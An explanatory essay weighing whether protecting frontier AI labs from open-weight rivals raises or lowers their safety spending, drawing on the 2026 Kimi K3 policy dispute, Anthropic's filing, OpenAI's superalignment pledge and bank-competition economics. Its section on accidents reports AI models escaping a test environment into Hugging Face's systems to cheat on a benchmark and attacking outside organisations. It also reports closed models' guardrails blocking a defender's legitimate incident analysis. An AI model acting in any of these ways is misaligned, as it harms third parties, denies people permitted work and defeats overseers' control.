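# Does protecting frontier AI labs from open-weight competition raise or lower their safety spending?

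## Open-weight models, proposals to restrict them and the meaning of safety spending

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer publishes its weights, the numerical parameters that training produces, so that anyone with enough hardware can download, run and modify it. The frontier labs that train the most capable models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, mostly keep their weights private and sell access. Good open-weight models give their customers a cheaper alternative, so government restrictions on these models can protect the labs' business, whether or not officials intend it. People disagree about whether such protection would lead the labs to spend more or less on preventing harm. The question became practical in July 2026, when US officials weighed a ban on Chinese open-weight models.

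### Terms

Open weights are not the same as full open source, because a developer can publish the weights but keep the training data and code private. The largest models need specialised chips in a data centre, so a customer who gets the weights for free still pays for computing power. Hedlin (2026) points out in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that users can often remove the guardrails from a model they have downloaded, and that its developer cannot recall it. Most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese, and they generally trail the best closed models by some months.

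Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger model. Frontier labs routinely distil their own large models into smaller ones, but their terms of service forbid competitors from distilling the labs' models. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, describes this contested form in *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*. A company queries a rival's model hundreds of thousands or millions of times and trains its own model on the answers, which saves it much of the cost of training.

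Shielding is any public measure that reduces the competition frontier labs face from open-weight models, whatever its stated purpose. A ban on open-weight models is the clearest example. Export controls on chips, penalties for distillation and government purchasing rules also count, to the extent that they hold back open-weight rivals or keep customers away from them. Measures by foreign governments can count too. Uren (2026) reported in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that Beijing was considering stopping its companies from publishing weights, which would have a similar effect on American labs.

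### The dispute of July 2026

On 16 July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (Axios, 2026) reports that developers in blind tests by the evaluator Arena preferred K3 to every leading American model for front-end coding. Moonshot priced it well below the premium American models, though close to Anthropic's mid-range models, and promised to publish the weights on 27 July. The company conceded that K3 still trailed the most powerful proprietary models.

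Four days after the launch, Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported that some officials wanted to revive plans for de facto bans on Chinese models. Parts of the administration had considered several such plans in 2025, including placing Chinese labs on the Entity List, a trade blacklist, but colleagues who feared that regulation would stifle innovation had blocked them all. By July 2026 some of those colleagues had left, and the security hawks had a new argument in K3. A source close to the administration also told Axios that every three to five months, leading labs or their allies brought officials an idea for banning open-source models.

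David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House on AI, had made much the same accusation in public on 19 July, writing that the leading closed labs "want the government to eliminate their open-source competition". He was accusing them of regulatory capture, in which rules end up serving the dominant companies instead of the public. The labs' public statements were milder. According to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*, both had warned policymakers about powerful open-weight models. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had argued that a developer who releases weights can no longer revoke access, update guardrails or prevent misuse. OpenAI had warned against distillation and called for a "national framework" for evaluating models, without explaining how it would work. Its spokesperson denied that Chinese progress was an argument against openness. None of this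 amounts to asking for a ban. The claim that labs lobbied for one in private comes from a source Axios did not name in either article.

Officials then turned to distillation. By 24 July Michael Kratsios, director of the White House's science and technology office, had accused Moonshot of covertly distilling American models on a large scale, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said sanctions were "on the table". Moonshot denied the accusation. Uren noted that even Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, doubted that distillation could account for K3's performance.

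On the same day, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, published an open letter urging Washington to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* pointed out that the first signatories included Microsoft, Meta and IBM, but no company that sells access to a closed frontier model. *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), the letter as posted by Microsoft, acknowledges that modified versions of a released model are hard to trace or reverse. But it argues that open weights lower costs, free customers from dependence on a single supplier and let many outside researchers find and fix weaknesses. Google and OpenAI signed over the weekend, but Anthropic did not.

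Amodei answered in a statement on Anthropic's website on 27 July, the day Moonshot published K3's weights. He wrote that the company "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". He argued that a ban would not address the danger, because legitimate American businesses are not the people likely to misuse a model. He conceded that a ban "would protect US AI companies from competition" but denied that this had ever been his aim. He instead backed keeping advanced chips from China, cracking down on industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He also rejected the letter's claim that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers.

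The denial is consistent with Anthropic's public record, but it does not settle whether the company favours shielding in the wider sense. Chip controls and action against distillation would both slow the Chinese developers who publish the strongest open weights. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* put the criticism most bluntly, describing Anthropic's approach as an indirect way of eliminating its main open-source competitors. Amodei would reply that he is concerned about an authoritarian state at the frontier and that the open weights are incidental. Both descriptions can be true of the same policy, so the definition of shielding leaves out motive.

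Nearly every position involves a commercial interest. In *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, Forlini (2026) observed that Nvidia sells the chips that run open models, and that companies such as Replit, which builds its products on other firms' models, want cheaper suppliers. But commercial interest doesn't fully explain the positions, since OpenAI and Google signed the letter even though they sell mostly closed models. Forlini suggests that OpenAI may fear competition less than it fears a government that decides which models companies can offer.

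### Policy from August to December 2026

The US government's next step, if anything, worked against the frontier labs. On 4 August the White House showed leading AI companies a voluntary framework for testing new models before release, and American open-weight models were reportedly exempt (Hess, 2026, *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*). Sources quoted in Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) said the framework covered closed American models with state-of-the-art cyber capabilities, and that open-weight models might be reviewed later if they became much more capable.

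Zhou (2026) reported in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* that, by mid-October, the administration had neither banned Chinese open-weight models from the commercial market nor put their makers on the Entity List over distillation. Congress was considering narrower bills to keep the models out of federal and defence purchasing. In late November the government imposed export restrictions on an Alibaba subsidiary. According to IANS's *US curbs exports to Megaspeed, Alibaba unit* (2026), the stated reason was the risk that advanced computing equipment would reach unauthorised users, not Alibaba's open-weight models.

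The fullest statement from Congress came on 20 November from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party. After a seven-month investigation, they found that Chinese open-weight models were already in wide use across the American economy, chiefly because they were cheap, easy to customise and close to the frontier in performance. Their recommendations begin with building an American alternative and also include tracking which models companies run, sharing information about threats and penalising illicit extraction. Penalties for extraction would shield the frontier labs, but a strong American open-weight model would give them another competitor. At the start of December 2026, Washington had debated a general ban for more than four months without adopting one. McGuire, who favours barring American businesses and cloud providers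 from dealing in Chinese models, predicted in the summer that this would happen within a year.

### Two answers

Those who expect protection to improve safety argue that it gives labs more money and time. A lab whose customers have no cheap substitute earns wider margins, which it can spend on safety researchers, on computing power for tests and on holding back a finished model until the tests are done. It also has more future profit to lose from a disaster. McGuire made a related case to Froman about countries, arguing that a larger American lead would give the United States time to write good rules, whereas a narrow one makes regulation politically hard and tempts Chinese labs to cut corners. He also warned that American companies could not justify spending billions on frontier models that others can copy for nothing. That warning concerns investment in general, and it supports the case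 for safety only if labs would put some of the protected return into safety rather than all of it into larger models.

Some people expect protection to make labs complacent because customers would find it harder to leave. A lab that cannot lose its customers has less reason to fix what they complain about, and its extra profit may go to shareholders or the next training run. The signatories of the letter that Microsoft posted also argued that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. This reasoning has a gap too, because outside scrutiny of open models makes a closed lab more careful only if customers, regulators or rivals act on what the researchers learn.

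The accidents of that summer fit either account. In July OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts open models, in an attempt to cheat on a benchmark. Anthropic afterwards reported that its own models had attacked three organisations. Just Security observed that both labs discovered the breaches only days or weeks later. Supporters of protection can blame haste under competitive pressure, while opponents can answer that the labs were careless even though they were the richest in the field and still ahead.

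### Four outcomes

People disagree partly because they treat four outcomes as one: the amount a lab spends on safety, the fraction of its total research and development that this spending makes up (the safety share), the speed of development, and the harm that results. Safety spending includes the money, staff and computing power a lab devotes to preventing harm from its models, and the time it delays releases for that purpose.

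The amount a lab spends on safety and safety's share of its research budget can move in opposite directions. Suppose a lab spends $10 billion a year on research and development, including $1 billion (10 per cent) on safety. The government restricts its open-weight rivals, the lab's revenue grows, and it doubles its research budget to $20 billion while raising safety spending to $1.5 billion. Safety spending rises by half, but its share falls to 7.5 per cent because only 5 per cent of the new money goes to safety. The share falls whenever safety's portion of the new money is smaller than its existing share. Spending on everything else in the budget grows from $9 billion to $18.5 billion.

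The kind of risk determines whether the amount of safety spending or its share of a laboratory's total spending matters more. The amount is the better guide if preventing harm is a task of roughly fixed size, such as running a given set of tests on each new model. But if every advance in capability brings new hazards to study, safety spending has to keep pace with the laboratory's other spending, and a falling share is a bad sign even when the amount is rising.

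Safety spending is also separate from the speed of development. Holding back a finished model for two months counts as safety spending, but it doesn't slow development if the lab is training the model's successor in the meantime. One lab's restraint also doesn't slow the field if its rivals carry on.

People ultimately care about harm, and lab spending is only one of the things that affect it. Open-weight models can cause harm themselves. The House Homeland Security Committee and its partner put the cost of removing the safeguards from a recent Chinese model at a few thousand dollars of computing power. Open-weight models can also prevent harm. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the July attack with closed frontier models, their guardrails blocked the work because the labs could not tell a defender from an attacker. The company then ran GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own hardware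 and finished in hours a job that usually takes days. Whether a restriction raises or lowers safety spending at Anthropic or OpenAI, it could therefore leave the world better or worse off.

### Competition for customers and competition for the lead

Frontier labs compete for current customers on price, quality and terms of service. They also compete to build the most capable model first, because they expect leadership to bring extra profit, influence or both. The two contests are connected, since revenue from current customers helps pay for training future models, but a rival can be strong in one and weak in the other.

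Open-weight models affect the competition for customers. Replit's president, Michele Catasta, told Forlini that Chinese models could "apply some price pressure" and that the whole industry would welcome it. If open models prevail, AI could become more like a commodity, with thinner margins for OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). At the end of July, Anthropic's business customers were still paying premium prices, as Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reported. But K3's weights had been public for only two days by then, too short a time for large companies to change suppliers.

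Open-weight models have a less clear effect on the race for the lead. A joint American and British government assessment, which McGuire cited, put K3 about six months behind the best American models in cyber capabilities. A developer that stays six months behind takes customers who don't need the best model, but it doesn't take the lead. If open-weight developers only take those customers, restricting their models would leave the race among the frontier labs unchanged, except that the labs would have more revenue to spend on it. But a close follower may also keep the leaders racing. If anyone can download a nearly equal model six months later, a lab can charge a premium for each new model for only about six months, and it has to keep releasing new ones to keep charging that premium.

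## What frontier labs disclose about their safety spending

Both accounts make predictions about safety spending, but as far as the public record shows, no frontier lab publishes what it spends on safety. The best financial evidence comes from Anthropic, which had to disclose its finances in October 2026 when it applied to sell shares to the public. OpenAI is still private, and Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, doesn't report DeepMind's safety work separately.

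### Anthropic's accounts

Anthropic filed its prospectus with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on 26 October and added third-quarter results a week later. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026), revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, up from $1.2 billion a year earlier. Spending on computing power and infrastructure rose more slowly, from $2.3 billion to $8.9 billion. Per dollar of revenue, this spending fell from about two dollars to about 55 cents.

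*Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) gives the figures for the two most recent quarters. The adjusted margin leaves out stock-based pay and charitable charges.

| | Second quarter 2026 | Third quarter 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Revenue | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Operating expenses | $10.6 billion | $17.5 billion |
| Operating result | $974 million profit | $567 million loss |
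| Adjusted operating margin | 19% | 15% |

Anthropic blamed the third-quarter loss mainly on $5.0 billion of computing power bought at short notice and a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching donations, as Rijo (2026) reported in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. Computing power bought at short notice costs much more than capacity booked years ahead.

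The company also reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half, but $72.4 billion of that was an accounting charge. Investors held notes that convert into shares, and the notes gained value as the company did. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, points out that Anthropic had raised $141 billion, still had $131 billion on hand, and had positive cash flow of $3.9 billion for the half. By the end of September it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated 17 November, proposed selling about 801 million new shares at $70 to $78 each, which would raise another $56 billion to $63 billion before fees.

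None of these figures lists safety separately, so nobody can work out from them what share of its spending Anthropic devotes to safety. Neither EconoTimes nor Nolan reports a safety total, and the ten main points that Mowshowitz drew from a close reading of the filing don't include a safety budget. American accounting rules require companies to disclose their total research and development costs, but they have no category for safety. The largest expense, computing and infrastructure, is not broken down by use, and the same chips can train a new model, answer customers' questions or test whether a model will help someone build a weapon.

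Anthropic's disclosed figures suggest that its safety spending is probably limited more by chips than by money in the short run. The company has $146.6 billion available and could pay for a much larger safety programme now, although it has also committed itself to about $895 billion of future purchases, nearly all for computing. It was paying a steep premium for extra capacity in the third quarter, so every chip that ran a safety experiment was one it could have used for customers or training. If so, a researcher would want to know how the company divides its computing power as well as how many dollars it spends on safety.

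### What the filing shows about competition

Anthropic told investors that price reductions on new model versions and contractual discounts had reduced its revenue growth between the second and third quarters by about $600 million, or about 3.5 per cent of third-quarter revenue. Nolan suggests that rivals' price cuts may be the cause. The timing would fit pressure from Kimi K3, which came out in July. But the $600 million can't be attributed to open-weight models, because OpenAI and Google also compete on price, and an AI company may cut prices because its own costs have fallen. Existing customers were not leaving the company either. Rijo reports a net revenue retention of about 900 per cent, which means that customers from a year earlier were spending roughly nine times as much.

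Anthropic's prospectus contains 94 pages of risks. In *The China Clause*, Zhou (2026) sorts the risks related to China into five themes, none of which is competition from open-weight models. The closest theme is distillation. Anthropic warns that rivals who copy its models could sell cheaper products and reproduce the models' capabilities without its safety controls. It also warns that strict Western regulation could let competitors in less regulated places move faster. Both warnings describe safety as a burden that some rivals avoid, which is what supporters of protection would expect a lab to say. But lawyers write risk factors to protect a company from lawsuits, so these sections list what might happen, with little about how likely it is or how managers would respond.

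A prospectus is also written for investors. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic plays down both the danger of its technology and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety because it wants to look like a normal company. But it has reason to stress that willingness to policymakers and prospective safety researchers. Both kinds of statement are weak evidence of how much it spends on safety.

Anthropic's legal structure allows its directors to defend safety spending that lowers profits, but does not require them to spend any particular amount. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company as a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose, in this case the responsible development of advanced AI. A trust whose members have no financial stake can elect a majority of the board.

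### OpenAI's promise of 20 per cent

OpenAI once gave a figure for its safety effort. In July 2023 Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, who were to lead its new "superalignment" team, announced in *Introducing Superalignment* that the company would dedicate 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then to a four-year effort to control AI systems much smarter than people.

Both leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its remaining members to other groups. Leike wrote on leaving that the team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Kahn (2024) cited unnamed sources in Fortune's *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous kind of AI* who said that the team never received anything close to the promised amount and that managers repeatedly turned down its requests. The sources also said OpenAI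 had never made clear how it would calculate the 20 per cent.

Even if OpenAI had kept this promise, the safety team's share of its computing power would have shrunk as the company's capacity grew, because the pledge covered only a fifth of the computing power secured by mid-2023. Josh You estimates in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, an Epoch AI analysis, that OpenAI's spending on computing grows about threefold a year. If its capacity had grown at the same rate and the safety team had kept a fixed amount equal to 20 per cent of the 2023 level, the team's share would have fallen to 6.7 per cent after one year, 2.2 per cent after two years and about 0.7 per cent after three.

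The episode shows that an announced budget can differ greatly from the resources a team receives, and that outsiders may learn of the difference only when people resign. It doesn't show that competition deprives safety teams of resources. OpenAI was the clear market leader for most of the period, and the strongest open-weight models were well behind. But OpenAI was also racing other labs and serving a fast-growing number of users, both of which used up chips.

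### Staff, papers, grants and grades

Without budgets, the most direct way for outsiders to gauge safety spending is to count safety staff, but the public counts are old and use different definitions. Goldman (2024), in Fortune's *Exodus at OpenAI*, reported an estimate made from memory by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and critic of the company, that the number of people there working on the long-term risks of highly capable AI had fallen from about 30 to 16. In the same month Shah, Farquhar and Dragan (2024), in *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind*, reported that their own team had grown by 39 per cent in 2023 and by a further 37 per cent so far in 2024. Neither figure covers the engineers who build misuse filters or the staff who handle abuse reports. Counts can also mislead when a lab breaks up a safety team, as OpenAI did, because its members may continue the same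 work in other teams.

Headcounts are also becoming a poorer measure of safety work as AI systems take over research. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes Anthropic's warning that its models "increasingly perform our research, including our safety research". A lab could double its safety work without hiring anyone, by giving its models more computing power for it. It could also add safety researchers and still see safety work fall behind if the rest of the company automated faster. Automated safety work may be worth less, however, because according to the same filing, a misaligned model could undermine the safety research it was doing.

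Published papers are easier to verify. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) identifies 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. It sorts them by research approach, which gives a fair picture of the labs' interests but a poor measure of their spending, because one paper may take a few weeks of a researcher's time and another a large training run. Labs also keep some results private, either because publishing them could be harmful, as with a method of defeating safeguards, or for commercial reasons. Stronger competition could make a lab more secretive and lead it to publish less, even if its safety spending stayed the same.

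Labs disclose the amounts of some grants to outside researchers, but these grants are small. In December 2023 OpenAI announced a $10 million programme for research on superhuman AI, in partnership with the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. By You's figures, Anthropic spent $433 million on computing that year and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. A lab could multiply its grants many times over without visibly changing the share of its spending that goes to safety. Anthropic's $2.0 billion charge for matching donations is much larger, and some of that money may reach charities that work on AI safety. However, the charge covers giving in general, and the company does not decide on its own which causes benefit.

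The AI Safety Index, from the non-profit Future of Life Institute, covers each company as a whole. Independent experts grade developers in six areas, such as risk assessment, governance and planning for existential risk, using public documents and the companies' answers to a questionnaire. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI each received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. The other five companies, including the open-weight developers DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai, got a D or lower. No company scored above a D on existential safety. The grades depend on disclosure as well as conduct, so a lab can improve its grade by publishing a policy it already had. They also can't show a fall in the share of spending that goes to safety if a company's documents stay the same.

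### What counts as safety

Even full access to a lab's accounts would not show clearly how much it spends on safety, because much of the work has more than one purpose. Alignment training, which teaches a model to behave as its developers intend, also makes the model more useful. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) reports that people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on human ratings to those of GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger but lacked that training. A lab with no interest in catastrophic risk would still pay for this. Counting all of it as safety spending would therefore make commercially motivated labs look responsible, but excluding it would ignore some of the work that makes models less likely to cause harm.

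Security spending raises the same difficulty. According to Zhou, Anthropic describes its model weights as a high-value target for state-sponsored theft. Guarding them keeps dangerous capabilities from thieves and also protects the company's most valuable property. This could mislead anyone studying how protection from open-weight rivals affects safety spending. If that protection made a lab's weights more valuable, the lab would have reason to guard them better, and its "safety" budget would then rise even if it did no more testing or alignment research.

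Delay is the safety cost most likely to go unrecorded. Suppose a finished model would earn a lab an extra $300 million a month, and the lab holds it back for two months to complete safety tests. The lab loses $600 million in revenue, but its accounts don't show the loss. Outsiders also have difficulty checking the reason for a delay, since a lab that is short of chips or unhappy with a model's quality can say that it is being careful. OpenAI and Anthropic both postponed work for safety reasons in the autumn of 2026, and those decisions may have cost more than many of the items a safety budget would list.

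In other industries, insurance premiums give a rough outside estimate of how dangerous a company is, but they may not do so for frontier AI labs. Anthropic warns in its filing that the insurance industry as a whole may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI accident, and insurers can't usefully price a loss they couldn't pay.

### What a lab would have to publish

A test of the two accounts would need figures for every quarter, starting at least a year before a major open-weight release and using the same definitions throughout. At a minimum, each lab would have to disclose:

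- its total research and development spending, and the part that went to safety, with work that also improves the product and work on security shown separately;
- the share of its research computing power that safety teams used, including experiments that AI models ran on their behalf, alongside the share it had promised them;
- the number of people working mainly on safety, with a note of any reorganisation that changed the count;
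- for each model, the dates on which training ended, safety testing ended and the public got access, with the reason for any gap;
- revenue and price changes by product, so that researchers could see which parts of the business were exposed to open-weight competition.

An outside auditor would have to check what a lab counts as safety spending, because a lab under public pressure could raise the reported figure just by relabeling existing work as safety work.

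Even good accounts from a single lab would not show whether competition raises or lowers safety spending. Kimi K3 came out in July 2026, the same month OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems. If a lab's safety spending jumped in August, the cause could be the new competitor, the break-in or the political attention that followed both. Researchers would need accounts from several labs that differed in how much business they stood to lose to open-weight models. If competition reduces safety spending, the most exposed labs should have cut theirs relative to the others, and if competition keeps labs careful, they should have raised it.

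## Whether higher profits give firms more reason to prevent accidents

Nobody can tell from the labs' accounts how protection from open-weight rivals would affect safety, so people argue from economic theory and the history of other industries. Supporters of protection argue that profit both pays for safety work and gives labs a reason to avoid disasters.

A policy can change a lab's ability to pay for safety without changing its motive to prevent accidents, and vice versa. If a government gave a lab $10 billion, the lab could afford more safety research, but it would lose no more future business from an accident than before. If the government instead promised to keep open-weight rivals out of the lab's market from 2029, the lab would earn nothing extra today but would have more to lose from an accident before then. A lab that already has plenty of cash should therefore spend more on safety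 in response to the promise, but not in response to the grant.

### How future profit can keep a firm honest

Adam Smith observed in 1776 that goldsmiths and jewellers earned more than many workers of equal or greater skill, because customers trusted them with precious metals. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, worked out when such extra pay keeps a seller honest. In their model, a firm promises high quality to customers who can't judge it before they buy. No court enforces the promise, and the managers care only about money. The firm can cheat by making the cheapest acceptable version and selling it at the full price. After one period, every customer finds out and never buys a high-quality product from the firm again.

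Under perfect competition the price only just covers the firm's costs, so an honest firm earns nothing beyond a normal return and loses nothing when customers leave. It therefore cheats. Customers foresee this and refuse to pay for more than the minimum quality, and the better product disappears from the market even though news of cheating reaches everyone. A price above cost can bring it back, because the firm must then choose between a lasting stream of extra profit and a single larger gain. If honesty earns R in extra profit each year, cheating earns G once, and the interest rate is r, the firm stays honest as long as

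R / r > G / (1 + r).

At an interest rate of 5 per cent, a firm earns more by staying honest unless the gain from cheating is more than 21 times the yearly extra profit. At 20 per cent, that threshold falls to six times. A firm that gives little weight to the future, perhaps because it expects its technology to be obsolete soon, needs a much larger extra profit to make honesty worthwhile.

Klein and Leffler assume that anyone may enter the market, so their argument is not a case for keeping rivals out. The extra profit attracts new firms, which can't undercut the old ones because customers take a low price as a sign of cheating. The firms compete instead by sinking money into advertising, a brand or specialised equipment, until the extra profit gives them only a normal return on that investment. A firm that cheats still loses that investment. In the same way, a frontier lab in a competitive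 market could lose the billions it had spent on training a model and building a reputation. It would lose less on its chips, which it could rent to someone else.

The assumption that customers treat a low price as a warning is weak for AI. The House Homeland Security Committee found that American companies adopted Chinese open-weight models largely because they were cheap. Many customers evidently don't see a low price as a bad sign. If they can check for themselves that a cheap model writes good code, they have no reason to pay a premium to guarantee coding quality. But that premium also gave the lab a reason to be careful about risks its customers can't check. Restricting open-weight models could restore some of that premium.

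The argument also works only if customers learn about cheating and remember it. If new customers don't know the firm's history, cheating is more profitable and the premium has to be larger. If everyone knows when the firm will stop trading, no premium is large enough. The firm will cheat in its last period because it has no future sales to lose, so customers won't pay for quality in that period. The firm then has no reason to maintain quality in the period before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period.

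### A worked example

A lab that neglects safety may go undetected for years, unlike the cheating firm in Klein and Leffler's model. It may never have an accident, and a careful lab may have one through bad luck. A model of whether a lab neglects safety therefore has to multiply the loss from an accident by the probability of one.

Suppose a lab that spends nothing on safety has a probability p0 of causing a serious accident, and that spending s billion dollars reduces this to p0·exp(−ks). The number k measures how effective each billion is. Let F be the lab's future profit, valued in today's money, and L the fraction of it that the lab would lose in an accident. L times F is then the value at stake, the future profit that an accident would destroy. A lab that cares only about money chooses s to minimise the sum of its safety spending and its expected loss:

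s + p0·exp(−ks)·L·F.

It should keep spending until one more billion would reduce the expected loss by exactly a billion. That gives

s = ln(k·p0·L·F) / k,

or zero if k·p0·L·F is less than 1.

The figures below are invented for illustration. With p0 = 0.2 and k = 0.1, each extra billion removes roughly a tenth of the remaining risk.

| | Future profit (F) | Fraction lost (L) | Value at stake | Best safety spending | Remaining accident risk |
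| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No protection | $100 billion | 1 | $100 billion | $6.9 billion | 10% |
| Protection, customers can still leave | $150 billion | 1 | $150 billion | $11.0 billion | 6.7% |
| Protection, many customers have nowhere to go | $150 billion | 0.5 | $75 billion | $4.1 billion | 13.3% |

If protection raises a lab's future profit from $100 billion to $150 billion and changes nothing else, the lab spends $4.1 billion more on safety and its accident risk falls by a third. But protection may also remove the alternatives customers would switch to after an accident. If an accident would then cost the lab only half its future profit, the lab spends $2.8 billion less on safety than it would without protection, despite its higher future profit.

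Protection therefore raises safety spending only if it raises L times F. In this example F grows by half, so L can fall to two-thirds of its original value before the lab becomes less careful than it was at the start. How far L would fall depends on which competitors remain. If open-weight models were banned, Anthropic's customers could still move to OpenAI or Google, so L might hardly change. L would fall much further if an accident discredited every closed lab at once, because without the ban customers would have moved mainly to open-weight models.

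Under the formula, safety spending also grows more slowly than profit once a lab is large, because each doubling of the value at stake adds $6.9 billion. With L at 1, a lab expecting $150 billion of future profit spends 7.3 per cent of that sum on safety, and a lab expecting $600 billion spends 4.1 per cent. If research budgets grew in line with expected profit, safety's share of them would shrink even as the amount more than doubled. Below $50 billion at stake, the best amount to spend is zero, so protection that lifted a struggling lab past that point would give it a financial reason to spend on safety.

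The formula leaves out harm to people outside the company. Suppose the accident would also cost outsiders $500 billion. A lab that counted their losses as its own would spend about $25 billion on safety in either of the first two rows of the table, whereas protection raises actual spending only from $6.9 billion to $11.0 billion. Liability law can make the lab pay for some of the harm, but only up to what the company owns. L is also close to zero for harm that nobody traces to the lab, such as a crime planned with the help of its model. Higher profit therefore gives the lab almost no extra reason to prevent such harm, even if many people suffer.

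This reasoning applies to a company that cares only about money. But Anthropic's directors may legally sacrifice profit for safety, and managers at any lab may fear a catastrophe for reasons other than lost profit. Such people would spend more on safety than the formula implies at every level of profit, and protection would affect their spending mainly by giving them more cash.

### Banks

Economists have tested the idea most thoroughly on banks. A bank's "franchise value" or "charter value" is the future profit it loses if it fails, so it closely corresponds to the value at stake. Because governments insure deposits or rescue depositors, outsiders bear much of the loss when a bank fails, as they would in an AI disaster.

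*Liberalization, Moral Hazard in Banking, and Prudential Regulation* (Hellmann, Murdock and Stiglitz, 2000) models a bank that can lend prudently or gamble. The gamble has a lower average return, but the bank keeps the winnings if it succeeds and leaves depositors or their insurer with most of the loss if it fails. Suppose gambling adds $10 million to the bank's expected profit this year and brings a 20 per cent chance of failure. If the bank's franchise value (the value of its expected future profits) is $100 million, gambling would lose it $20 million of that on average, so it lends prudently. If competition cuts the franchise value to $40 million, the average loss falls to $8 million, so the bank gambles.

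The usual remedy is a capital requirement, which makes the owners put more of their own money into the bank. Hellmann and colleagues show that this gives the owners more to lose this year but, because capital is expensive, also lowers the bank's future profit and therefore its franchise value. They recommend also capping the interest banks may offer depositors, which would stop banks from competing their profits away.

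Such a ceiling protects banks from one another, so the paper is a reasonable precedent for shielding AI labs from competition. But in the model, a regulator inspects every bank at the end of each period and closes any that can't repay its depositors. A bank that gambles and loses therefore forfeits all its future profit, so L is 1 by law. Protection for AI labs would include no such rule unless a government added one.

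The best-known test is by Keeley (1990), in *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking*. Keeley wanted to know why American deposit insurance, which had worked well for most of its 50 years, ran into serious trouble only in the early 1980s. He used data on 85 large bank holding companies from 1970 to 1986 to test whether new competition had reduced banks' charter values, leading them to take more risk with their assets and hold less capital. According to Hellmann and colleagues, the results showed that reforms that increased competition went together with lower charter values and more failures. But interest rates and the wider economy also changed sharply in those years, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of competition.

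Nineteenth-century American banking provides a cleaner test. Federal law then required the founders of a national bank to raise a minimum amount of capital, and the minimum doubled once a town's population passed 6,000 at the latest census. The higher minimum applied only to new banks, so when a town crossed the line, its existing banks gained protection from newcomers while their own legal obligations stayed the same. *The Effects of Banking Competition on Growth and Financial Stability* (Carlson, Correia and Luck, 2018) compares towns just above and just below the line after the censuses of 1870, 1880 and 1890, using the balance sheets of all national banks from 1867 to 1904.

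Over the following decade, about 0.25 to 0.3 fewer national banks opened in each protected town. This was a substantial difference because most towns had only one or two. The failure rate of existing banks was about 5 percentage points lower in the protected towns, and the average bank had only a 4 per cent chance of failing. Protected banks also held more of their owners' money relative to their loans. The country had no central bank or deposit insurance at the time, so bankers could not expect a rescue.

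Banks responded to the threat of competition as well as to actual rivals. Carlson and colleagues found a similar response in towns where the number of banks never changed. Lending also slowed as soon as the census results came out, before they could have affected how many banks entered. An open-weight model might likewise affect a lab's decisions before it takes many of the lab's customers.

The experiment is better evidence about speed than about safety spending, however. Protected banks were safer largely because they expanded their lending more slowly. It grew by 13 to 15 percentage points less over the decade, against average growth of about 27 per cent. Farm output per person was also lower in protected towns. The equivalent for an AI lab would be to train and release models more slowly, which it might do without adding anyone to its safety team. *A comment on "The Effects of Banking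 Competition on Growth and Financial Stability"* (Calef, Chzhen and colleagues, 2024) repeated the analysis and found that the results mostly held, though the choice of towns and control variables affected some of them.

Modern evidence is mixed. American states once restricted banks from opening branches across state lines, and lifted those limits at different times. In *Does Competition Affect Bank Risk?*, Jiang, Levine and Lin (2023) used the timing of these changes and the distances between states to estimate how much new competition each bank faced. They found that stronger competition cut profits and charter values, pushed banks into riskier services and materially increased their risk. But an older study by Jayaratne and Strahan, discussed by Carlson and colleagues, found that branching reform made the banking system safer. The reform also made it easier for banks to spread their risks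 and take over badly run rivals, so the older result may have little to do with how competition affects a banker's caution.

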